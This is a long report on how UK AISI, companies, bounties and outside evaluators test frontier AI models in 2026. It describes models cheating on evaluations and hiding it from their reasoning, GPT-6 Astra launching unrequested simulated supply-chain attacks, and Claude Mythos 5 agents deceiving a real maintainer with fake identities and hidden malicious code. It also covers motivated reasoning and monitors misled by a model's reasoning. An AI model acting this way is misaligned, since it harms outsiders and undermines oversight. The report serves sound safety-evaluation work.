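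Asking models whether they had cheated was unreliable. They didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, though in some cases it showed the model considering whether an action would be cheating and then going ahead. A company that relies on its models' confessions or written reasoning will therefore miss some of this behaviour.

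AISI doesn't claim that the models meant to deceive anyone. A model that has just been told to hack something may misunderstand where the hacking is supposed to stop. But these tests have an advantage over the research scenarios, because the testers hadn't designed or adjusted them to elicit cheating. They also show that a clean result in one setting is weak evidence about behaviour in another, since Opus 4.7 had neither started nor continued any sabotage in April but cheated here.

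Cheating can also spoil capability evaluations, because a model that finds the answer online seems to have solved a problem it couldn't solve. AISI reads transcripts by hand to make sure this hasn't inflated its published results. It notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do.

### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

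In September 2026, AISI published a test of more serious rule-breaking, a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the target depends on. AISI ran the test before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, two months after AI agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

This time the whole environment was simulated. The models had a legitimate security task with a limited scope, but software outside that scope was also available to attack. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding writes that earlier attempts at the task had failed, the internet seemed to be available, and other AI models simulated the results of each action. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers that are meant to block such attacks.

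In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably not due to chance. If each model had 48 runs, for example, 14 and 3 attacks would give these percentages, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

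Ambiguous instructions don't fully explain the result. OpenAI noted that in the July incident, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. But when AISI rewrote the simulation's instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated targets outside that scope.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, but it doesn't help much if Astra treats any reply other than a refusal as approval. A test in which a person refused permission would show more about whether Astra respects a limit.

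OpenAI reported that in its own alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct. OpenAI's statement covers many kinds of restriction, and a model can improve on most of them while getting worse on one. AISI's headline figure depends on skill as well as willingness because it counts only completed attacks, so GPT-5.5 would still have scored zero if it had tried and failed. But skill doesn't fully explain the difference, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate overall.

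AISI regards the models' awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results. The worry in the sabotage tests was that models would behave better because they had recognised a test, but here they might behave worse, because a model that has concluded that the developers and their software are imaginary may treat the attack as part of a game. The real rate could therefore be well below 29.2%, but AISI thinks, based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

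Anthropic ran its own simulation and found severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected organisations, and in about 30% with the next version, Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The company cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour.

Astra's 29.2% and Mythos 5.1's 30% aren't comparable. AISI counted completed supply-chain attacks, while Anthropic counted severely harmful actions, which could be a broader or a narrower category. Different testers also designed the scenarios, and the rate depends heavily on how tempting they made the harmful option. Astra might have scored much lower or much higher in Anthropic's simulation.

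Comparisons within each test are more useful. Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5. Which change was larger depends on the measure. Astra's rate was 4.6 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Mythos 5's was 2.7 times that of Mythos 5.1. Measured in odds, as in the study of environments, the change was about sixfold for Astra and ninefold for Mythos. The fall from 80% to 30% does not necessarily mean that Anthropic made the model less willing to do harm, since the newer model may have been better at recognising the simulation. An outside team could help to settle this by running both companies' models through the same scenarios, including some that neither company had seen.

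The classifiers in OpenAI's public product should block much of what Astra did in the test. AISI thinks companies may also need to confine and monitor such models, though it warns that both precautions could become less reliable as models improve.

### Control measures

Tests of control measures, such as monitors and human auditors, need a stand-in for a hostile model. A realistic one is hard to specify because nobody knows how a highly capable model would act against its operators. Testers who write the attacker's strategy themselves cover only the strategies they can think of, so UK AISI wants to train hostile behaviour into the stand-in. Testers must also decide how much information about the monitor to give the stand-in, and giving it too little will make a weak measure look strong. AISI found weaknesses in internal monitors at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and reported them to the companies.

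## The 2026 incident in the UK institute's own testing

In late July 2026, agents in one of UK AISI's capability evaluations had access to the real internet, and some used it against people unconnected to the institute. Nobody had planned to test how the models would treat outsiders, so the incident is a rare record of what agents did when they could reach real targets.

### Four days in July

The evaluation compared two cyber ranges, one old and one new. From 25 to 28 July, AISI tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. The agents had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. As usual in its cyber tests, AISI switched off the developers' classifiers. It also gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

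One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, failed to get in and searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It found a software project whose name matched a theme of the range, and then a second developer whose email domain matched a record on the simulated network, both by coincidence. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent reasoned that if it planted malicious code in the second developer's software, a machine on the range would install the update and let it in.

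It kept trying for 34 hours. It offered the project a working bug fix with malicious code hidden alongside it, and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides what goes into the software, to accept the fix. It also sent the developers messages, some with harmful files, and left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malicious code and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent claimed to have left the code in by accident, replaced it with a new version and used a second account to vouch for itself. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent, and its replies made him begin to doubt himself, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that he had been right, and the maintainer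 rejected the code.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did less, and its target was still the range. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, in a single run, the model opened accounts with six providers of internet services, got past checks meant to keep bots out, and made its attack tools reachable from the public internet.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and helped it remove what the agent had left behind. In its account, published on 4 August, AISI said it had found no evidence of real-world harm, but that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that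 avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

The one-hour response was quick, but the first unsanctioned actions had taken place three days before the alert. AISI had general network monitoring but nothing built to monitor this evaluation as it ran. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praised the thoroughness of the institute's 35-page technical report, but asked why it was running such tests without better monitoring four days after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. AISI also had a warning from its own study of cheating, published on 21 July, in which one model had used the internet to go beyond its task. AISI says it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

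### Counting runs instead of actions

AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of them belonged to one agent's campaign, so the totals don't mean that Mythos 5 misbehaved eight or nine times as often as Sol. The number of runs in which anything went wrong is more informative. There were ten, and both of Sol's actions came from the same run, so the other nine must have been Mythos 5's.

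| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better for small counts than the usual formula. If the runs were independent and the conditions were equal, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol about 2% of the time.

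But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. If one run led to several others, the nine bad runs are weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than they appear, and the true intervals are wider. The Hacker News also notes that AISI's report doesn't establish that the two models faced matching conditions.

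The 20.9% includes four runs in which Mythos 5 exposed attack tools to the internet, much as Sol did, so it isn't the rate at which the model attacked people. Exposing the tools is far less serious than a campaign to deceive a maintainer.

### The model, the instructions and the set-up

In August, AISI found causes in all three. The set-up gave agents open internet access, and nobody monitored them live. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules.

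The instructions didn't forbid agents from using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. AISI says it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told not to do these things.

The model's persistence also contributed. In some runs, agents misbehaved even though they had the information they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

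AISI couldn't say in August whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. The model's written reasoning supported both readings. At first it ruled out one method because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table", according to Obsolete, but it later concluded that the consequences were genuine and carried on.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulator with no internet connection. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the attack.

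After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But even after 16, it went ahead with the attack every time the researchers let it continue, so its answers did not reliably predict what it would do. The researchers suggest that its alignment training may work less well during long, difficult tasks than in answers to direct questions, but they would need details of the training to check this.

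They also tried adding a section that told the model not to attack. This was the only change that made a large difference, cutting the attack rate from 100% to 12% (3 of 25 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%), though they found the remaining attacks concerning. Information about the victim had no visible effect. The drop supports AISI's view that the missing instructions contributed to the incident, and an instruction from the operators might influence the model more than a line in its own summary. But the remaining attacks show that an evaluator can't rely on instructions alone, and GPT-6 Astra's occasional attacks outside a clearly stated scope in September's simulation also suggest this.

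### Convenient mistakes

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file didn't indicate whether the maintainer was a human or an AI.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification for concluding that the maintainer was simulated, and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. They see this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reasons towards the conclusion that its plan is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly.

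The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer really was human, so a model could reach that conclusion with good arguments and had less need of bad ones. A stronger test would include cases in which the maintainer was simulated. If the model mistook simulated people for real ones just as often as the reverse, it would simply be bad at telling the two apart. The finding that Mythos 5 kept attacking after acknowledging the harm is harder to explain as honest confusion.

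In many of the runs that included an attack, the models never explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems. Such reasoning appeared in between 11% and 57% of those runs, depending on the model.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the replay experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly in part because it suspected it was in an alignment test. The result depends somewhat on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in just three models, all of them Anthropic's.

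Mythos 5 looks more unusual in Anthropic's own analysis. In replays from a particular point in the record, it launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The two results may differ because the companies' models and the starting points differed. AISI's replays began with the malicious code ready to submit, and a model may continue an attack it would not have started. That would also fit the original 122 runs, in which five of the seven models did nothing AISI classed as unsanctioned.

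The researchers gave their unedited transcripts to METR for an independent review. This outside check is useful because AISI had designed the faulty test and Anthropic had built the model, so each had a reason to see the other's work as the main cause. AISI was nevertheless open about its own mistakes. AISI (2026) introduced the October study by saying that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

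### What AISI changed

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before restarting them. The first was tighter control of internet access. AISI would add to its cyber ranges the detailed network controls it already had in all its other evaluations. Staff must now justify internet access, which was previously the default on the ranges. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* overstates this policy when it reports that the institute decided to run future evaluations without the internet.

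The second change was monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the rules while an evaluation is running. A monitor must be fast to stop a single harmful message, but the campaign against the maintainer lasted long enough that even a slow monitor could have cut it short.

Third, AISI redesigned its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its remit. Designers now have to limit in advance how far such behaviour could go. AISI also said it would add checks that a task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route, which would address the faulty prompts.

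On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. In the meantime, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first.

AISI describes the changes as a first phase, and it still has to find out whether similar behaviour went unnoticed in earlier tests. By early August it had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews. The government said on 12 October that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. It also plans to look at ways of identifying and reporting near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Near misses are worth collecting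 because they are likely to be more common than successful attacks and can reveal the same faults.

### Realism and containment

AISI had a good reason for leaving internet access enabled. Criminals have internet access, so a model that looks harmless without it may be dangerous when they use it. But red teaming depends on the consent of the target's owner, and the maintainer had never consented.

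Evaluators can give agents some of the internet's resources without giving them full access. AISI's agents needed access mainly to download tools, while the serious actions in July involved sending things out, such as messages and code. A test network could hold copies of common tools and block most outgoing traffic. This would make it harder to measure how well a model uses live information about a target. It would also make it impossible to test how well a model deceives strangers, but evaluators can study deception with volunteers.

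The containment also has to work when staff make mistakes. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people despite warnings*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and China's Moonshot AI have all disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents in recent months, so the problem isn't limited to government. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had connected them to the real internet. A false assurance like this is itself dangerous because it gives the model a good reason to treat real people as simulated.

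Even rare misbehaviour calls for strong containment because evaluators run so many tests. If one run in 100 went wrong, a batch of 122 independent runs would have a 71% chance of including at least one bad run.

Monitoring can catch some of what gets past the network controls, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may be misled by that reasoning. Anthropic found that the monitor it uses to review transcripts afterwards would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified. The alert that exposed AISI's incident came from network traffic, which looked suspicious regardless of the agent's reasoning about its targets.

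A sealed simulation protects outsiders best, but models may recognise it. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, out of their replays because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. They therefore couldn't tell whether it would have treated the maintainer as Mythos 5 did. They are now trying to make their simulations more realistic, and they advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated.

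## How government testing differs from testing inside the company

AISI found in July 2026 that dangerous tests are difficult to run safely, which raises the question of whether governments need to run them at all. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what is left for government testers to do if the largest AI companies are setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. The answer depends on what each kind of tester can see and what it stands to gain or lose.

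| | Company team | Public bug bounty | Private or non-profit evaluator | Government team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Find flaws before attackers do, without holding up the product | Win the reward | Build a reputation and keep its access | Protect the public, alongside the government's other aims |
| Expertise | The model and its safeguards | Whatever the participants bring | Specialist testing methods | Attack methods and classified knowledge of threats |
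| Access | Everything, including training | Usually the released product | Usually the released product or an API | Varies by agreement, up to unprotected models and safeguard designs |
| Time available | All of training and deployment | Weeks or months | Short before a release, open-ended afterwards | Days to weeks per test, months in a joint exercise |
| View across developers | Its own models, plus rivals' public products | Usually one company's products | Any public model | Several companies' unreleased models |
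| Power to delay a release | Can persuade the managers who decide | None | None | Usually none under a voluntary agreement |
| Publication | The company decides | The company usually decides | Free to publish on public models | Free to publish some results, but often leaves the details to the company |

### The company's own team

An internal team can test a model while it is still in training and then help change it. Anthropic says in its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its safety practices, that it runs its own evaluations at set intervals on its own infrastructure. Outside evaluators connect through an API, the interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model.

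Internal teams can also build defences that an outsider could only suggest. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that look for cyber abuse in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The company also improved its safeguards against universal jailbreaks that its own automated red teaming found. AISI still broke those safeguards in every round, but might have done so faster without this work.

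Companies also know what tasks their models do in practice. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Few outsiders could assemble such a realistic set of tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison is only reliable if misbehaviour was detected equally well in both models. If 80% of Sol's misbehaviour were flagged but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often.

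A large company can also pay for a lot of labour. In September 2025, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards across three campaigns. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI credits more than 5,000 hours to over 400 external testers and experts, an average of about 12 hours each. That total also includes campaigns on violent attacks and prompt injection, so if both figures refer to the same work, biology took up only part of it. SC Media describes the hours as internal and external red teaming together. On either description, the number includes external testers' work, so it doesn't measure how long OpenAI's internal team worked.

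Some of the campaigns in the system card were well designed. In one, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement compared GPT-5 with the older o3 as aids to planning a violent attack, without knowing which model was which. They judged GPT-5 safer 65% of the time. In another, two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection and reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI updated its safeguards before the release. SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers still claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 after its release.

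By autumn 2026, the companies described using both automated tests and human attacks. In October, OpenAI explained how it tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents. Business Standard reported in November that OpenAI backed up its automated evaluations with expert reviews, and that Google DeepMind had specialist teams attack its models by hand.

Anthropic was more critical of the usual methods, arguing in a paper published on 13 November that tests with a single prompt can miss what happens in a longer conversation. In one example, a user plans a romance scam but presents it as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the plan. Anthropic therefore fails a model that gives an inappropriate answer at any point in a simulated conversation. Under this rule, a model with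 a 1% chance of a bad answer at each turn, independently of the others, would fail about 26% of 30-turn conversations (1 − 0.99^30), compared with 1% of single-prompt tests.

Anthropic also warned that AI models used as graders may give higher scores to models from the same company. A developer that uses one of its models to grade another could therefore get an inflated score without anyone intending it. This bias is harder to deal with than ordinary commercial pressure because honest staff may not notice it.

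### Bounties and outside evaluators

A bounty attracts people the company would never have thought to hire. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), participants had to find one prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biological safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The first to succeed would win $25,000. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and raised the reward to $50,000.

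Public participation was limited to applicants who gave their name, affiliation and experience, were accepted by OpenAI, and signed a non-disclosure agreement. The GPT-5.5 contest also covered only one product, the desktop version of Codex. It required a single prompt that would get all five answers, which is harder than what an attacker may need to do, since an attacker could use a different prompt for each answer.

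Paying only the first winner also weakens the incentive. If 100 equally skilled people entered and one was certain to win, each would earn an average of $250 for what might be weeks of work. OpenAI also offered smaller awards for partial success, at its discretion. Anthropic runs its bounties, including one for flaws in its classifiers, through HackerOne, which manages such programmes.

Private and non-profit evaluators have more freedom to choose their targets and name them. FAR.AI, for example, could name the weak models in its published comparison of jailbreak resistance. But evaluators need the developer's permission to access a model before release, and the Associated Press points out that the big companies can limit their access or stop working with them.

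### What only a government may know

Much of what governments know about nuclear weapons is secret, so even a former weapons scientist hired by an AI company can't tell colleagues which of a model's answers would help a bomb-maker most. The best-documented attempt to work around this secrecy involves the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

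The NNSA began assessing Anthropic's models in April 2024. That November, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA staff were red teaming Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme due to run until February. Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive.

After a year of this work, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a defence. The NNSA listed indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a classifier.

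Testing the classifier raised another problem because the NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated more than 300 artificial prompts based on examples from the agency, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results against the expected labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

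In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

1 − 0.052h = 0.962

which makes h about 0.73. So out of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. With no false alarms in 80 tries, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%.

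Even a much lower rate would matter, because nearly everyone who discusses nuclear subjects with a chatbot has an innocent reason. Suppose one in 1,000 of these conversations is dangerous, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about ten harmless conversations for every dangerous one it caught.

By the time of the announcement, covered in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (21 August 2025), Anthropic was already using the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. The classifier raised some false alarms when events in the Middle East got people talking about nuclear weapons, flagging conversations that were only about the news. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

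The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is useful evidence because they hadn't written their prompts for this test. But Anthropic describes the prompts as deliberately concerning, and none of its figures measure how well the classifier detects disguised requests. A red team would have to attack the classifier itself to measure that.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the whole promise "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her argument is strong against the idea that Claude might leak a secret design, but weaker against a classifier that looks for people who seem to be working on a weapon, since they might also want help with unclassified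 engineering. The NNSA presumably spent part of its year of testing finding out how much help Claude could give, but the public doesn't know the answer.

### Comparing companies

A company that learns its safeguards took five hours to break doesn't know whether that is a good result. It can attack its rivals' released products, but it can't ask those rivals for helpful-only models or the designs of their next classifiers. An institute that has agreements with several developers can get both, and can tell each developer how its safeguards compare with the others'.

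When AISI compared the latest models at the end of 2025, they took between 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak, depending on the model. A government that had tested only the best-defended model would have greatly overestimated the industry's safeguards.

Companies will share their secrets only if the institute doesn't pass them on to competitors. AISI uses a code name for each main company and another for each round of pre-deployment testing, and divides its staff into groups that see only what they need to. Confidentiality also limits what the public learns from the comparison, because AISI has often published results without naming the models. A hospital choosing between two AI systems would learn more from FAR.AI's list.

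### Having no product to ship

AISI's case for independent testing is that an evaluator without a conflict of interest can check a company's claims and choose which risks to examine. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had generally become better at staying within its authorised scope, and anyone relying on that finding would not have expected AISI's result on supply-chain attacks.

An outside tester can also keep its questions secret. If a developer sees a test, it may train on the test, even by accident, and the next model's score will then be inflated. AISI has asked companies for guarantees that they won't log its tests. Anthropic says that external evaluations by eligible evaluators use settings that prevent it from storing the content.

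Independent testers have biases too, and AISI tries to limit them by planning its evaluations in advance. Before starting work on a new model, staff write and review the method, a draft of the report and the kind of headline claims they expect to make. This makes it harder to change the criteria later to fit the results, although the attacks still have to change as the testers learn about the model.

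A government has no model to sell, but it may have other reasons to want a particular result. In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the centre might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. The two officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so it is too early to say whether the arrangement has changed any result. The centre had stopped publishing its research, which makes any such change harder to detect.

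### Objections to government testing

Government testers depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, and voluntary agreements, unlike legal powers, can't prevent that. A developer can also leave too little time for thorough testing. In 2024, AISI expected automated tests to take a few days, or up to two weeks including the report. Full expert red teaming could take several weeks. A company that hands over its model a week before release will therefore get mostly automated tests, which AISI considers the least reliable.

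AISI's answer is to prepare its tests beforehand and perhaps do most of the work on an earlier version of the model. That version has to be similar enough to the final one, and AISI said that how to define "similar enough" was an open question. AISI also sees cooperation as an advantage because a company can use the findings to improve its safeguards.

A tester who needs an invitation may soften its findings to be invited back. AISI's dealings with OpenAI are some evidence against this. AISI published its results on Astra's unrequested attacks in September 2026, and by December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off, so OpenAI evidently didn't end the relationship over one embarrassing result. But outsiders can't tell whether AISI has withheld other results.

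Critics also complain about secrecy. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting the high-stakes outputs of AI systems on "institutional faith" alone. Khlaaf has made a similar point about companies. When Anthropic justified holding back a model as a public service, she told a reporter that withholding it prevented experts from checking the company's claims. The AI Now Institute republished her remarks.

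One proposed remedy is to make the tests public. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who established CAISI at NIST and now runs an AI company, calls for consistent verification against safety benchmarks that anyone can read and interpret. Public benchmarks would let outsiders repeat a government's tests. They would also let developers train on the questions, and questions about biological or nuclear weapons may be dangerous to publish. AISI has published Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, which helps others check its general approach but not a confidential result. The NNSA's list suggests another compromise, since the agency turned secret knowledge into something it could at least share with a company.

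People may also mistake a government test for approval. Anthropic, for instance, reported CAISI's view that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", and a customer could easily read that as a certificate. AISI says its tests don't certify a model as safe, but it says this in its own publications, whereas a company's announcement reaches its customers. An institute could reduce the problem by publishing a short statement of what it tested whenever a company cites its work.

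Toh also objects that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. AISI said in 2024 that it concentrated on the risks with the greatest potential for harm, areas where government has special expertise, and work that others weren't already doing. It also tested for harms to individuals and society then, but has since narrowed its focus.

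Companies do test for some of these other harms. Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 in 18 areas, including harassment, leaks of private information and emotional dependence on the model. It used more than 70 of its own experts and almost a million automated conversations. But Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its team can't replace an independent one. If governments test only for threats to national security, testing for harms to ordinary users falls largely to companies with a financial interest in the results and to evaluators with less access.

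### What each kind of tester has found

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent is the clearest case of a government team finding something a company had missed. OpenAI had already released the product, so its own testing had not caught the two software flaws. AISI similarly found product settings that let harmful content avoid moderation, though OpenAI was still developing some of the safeguards at the time.

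A company has the advantage of seeing real traffic, which is how Anthropic discovered a problem with the nuclear classifier. The NNSA knew what a dangerous conversation looks like, but the artificial prompts it checked did not prepare the classifier for a sudden public interest in the Middle East. Microsoft's team, working for a company with a stake in the product, found that GPT-5 needed to get better at recognising some users in mental or emotional distress, and OpenAI's own tests had given a similar result. A team that looked only for help with weapons would have missed this problem.

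FAR.AI published a comparison that named the weak models, which neither the companies nor the institutes had done. Google and xAI may already have known about some of the jailbreaks that worked on their models, but their customers could not have learned about them from a confidential report.

The contribution of bounties is harder to judge because participants in OpenAI's biological programme must keep their work confidential. The best public evidence of what a large group of attackers can do comes from Gray Swan's 2025 competition, where many of the best attacks also worked on models the attackers had never targeted.

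## Staff, skills, money and equipment

Testers can only find flaws they know how to look for. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent required knowledge of both conventional hacking and AI agents, and most exercises need a wider mix of skills. Few people with these skills already work in government, so the institutes have to compete for recruits with the companies they test.

### The skills an exercise needs

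The core skill is adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make AI models fail. Breaking the stronger system in the AI Security Institute's 40-fold comparison took a new jailbreak, so testers who could only repeat published attacks might have called it secure. For its Misuse sub-team, the institute looks for people who have published research on large language models at leading conferences, according to its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* notice.

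Cybersecurity specialists find flaws outside the model, such as the two in ChatGPT Agent, and write and mark tests of hacking skill. DIGIT reports that in 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time, the kind that requires up to ten years of experience. Someone with similar experience has to design such a task and check that the model solved it.

A tester with no scientific training can see that a model has stopped refusing, but can't tell whether its answer would work. Experts can also help show whether a model refuses the most dangerous questions. In autumn 2026 the testing company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 dual-use chemistry questions, meaning that the answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale developed the set with the American centre, and expert chemists chose the questions and rated how serious each one was. FedScoop's *Scale publishes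 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 frontier models were generally right half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. The models often disagreed with the experts about severity. Even when they recognised a question as dual-use, they usually answered it, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale could not have found this by counting refusals without the experts' ratings.

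Threat analysts know which answers would most help an attacker, as the NNSA did when it listed the warning signs for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Alignment researchers design situations that bring out behaviour ordinary tasks don't, such as one in which Claude Mythos Preview was given half-finished sabotage and sometimes continued it. Software engineers built the simulated workplace for AISI's sabotage tests, whose records most models couldn't tell from real ones. Statisticians help a team avoid seeing patterns that aren't there. Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, could separate the effect of conflicting goals from those of 11 other features because they set all 12 at random.

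One person may cover several of these fields, but AISI's Red Team seems to consist mainly of machine-learning researchers. MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors, lists six mentors from the team on its page *UKAISI Red-Team*. Four have biographies, none of which mentions biology, chemistry or intelligence work. The team can consult experts elsewhere in the institute and in government for that knowledge.

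### Pay, clearance and hiring

In its 2026 job advert for the Red Team, AISI offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, made up of a base salary and a technical allowance. It also pays 28.97% of the base salary, but none of the allowance, into a pension.

| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
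| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
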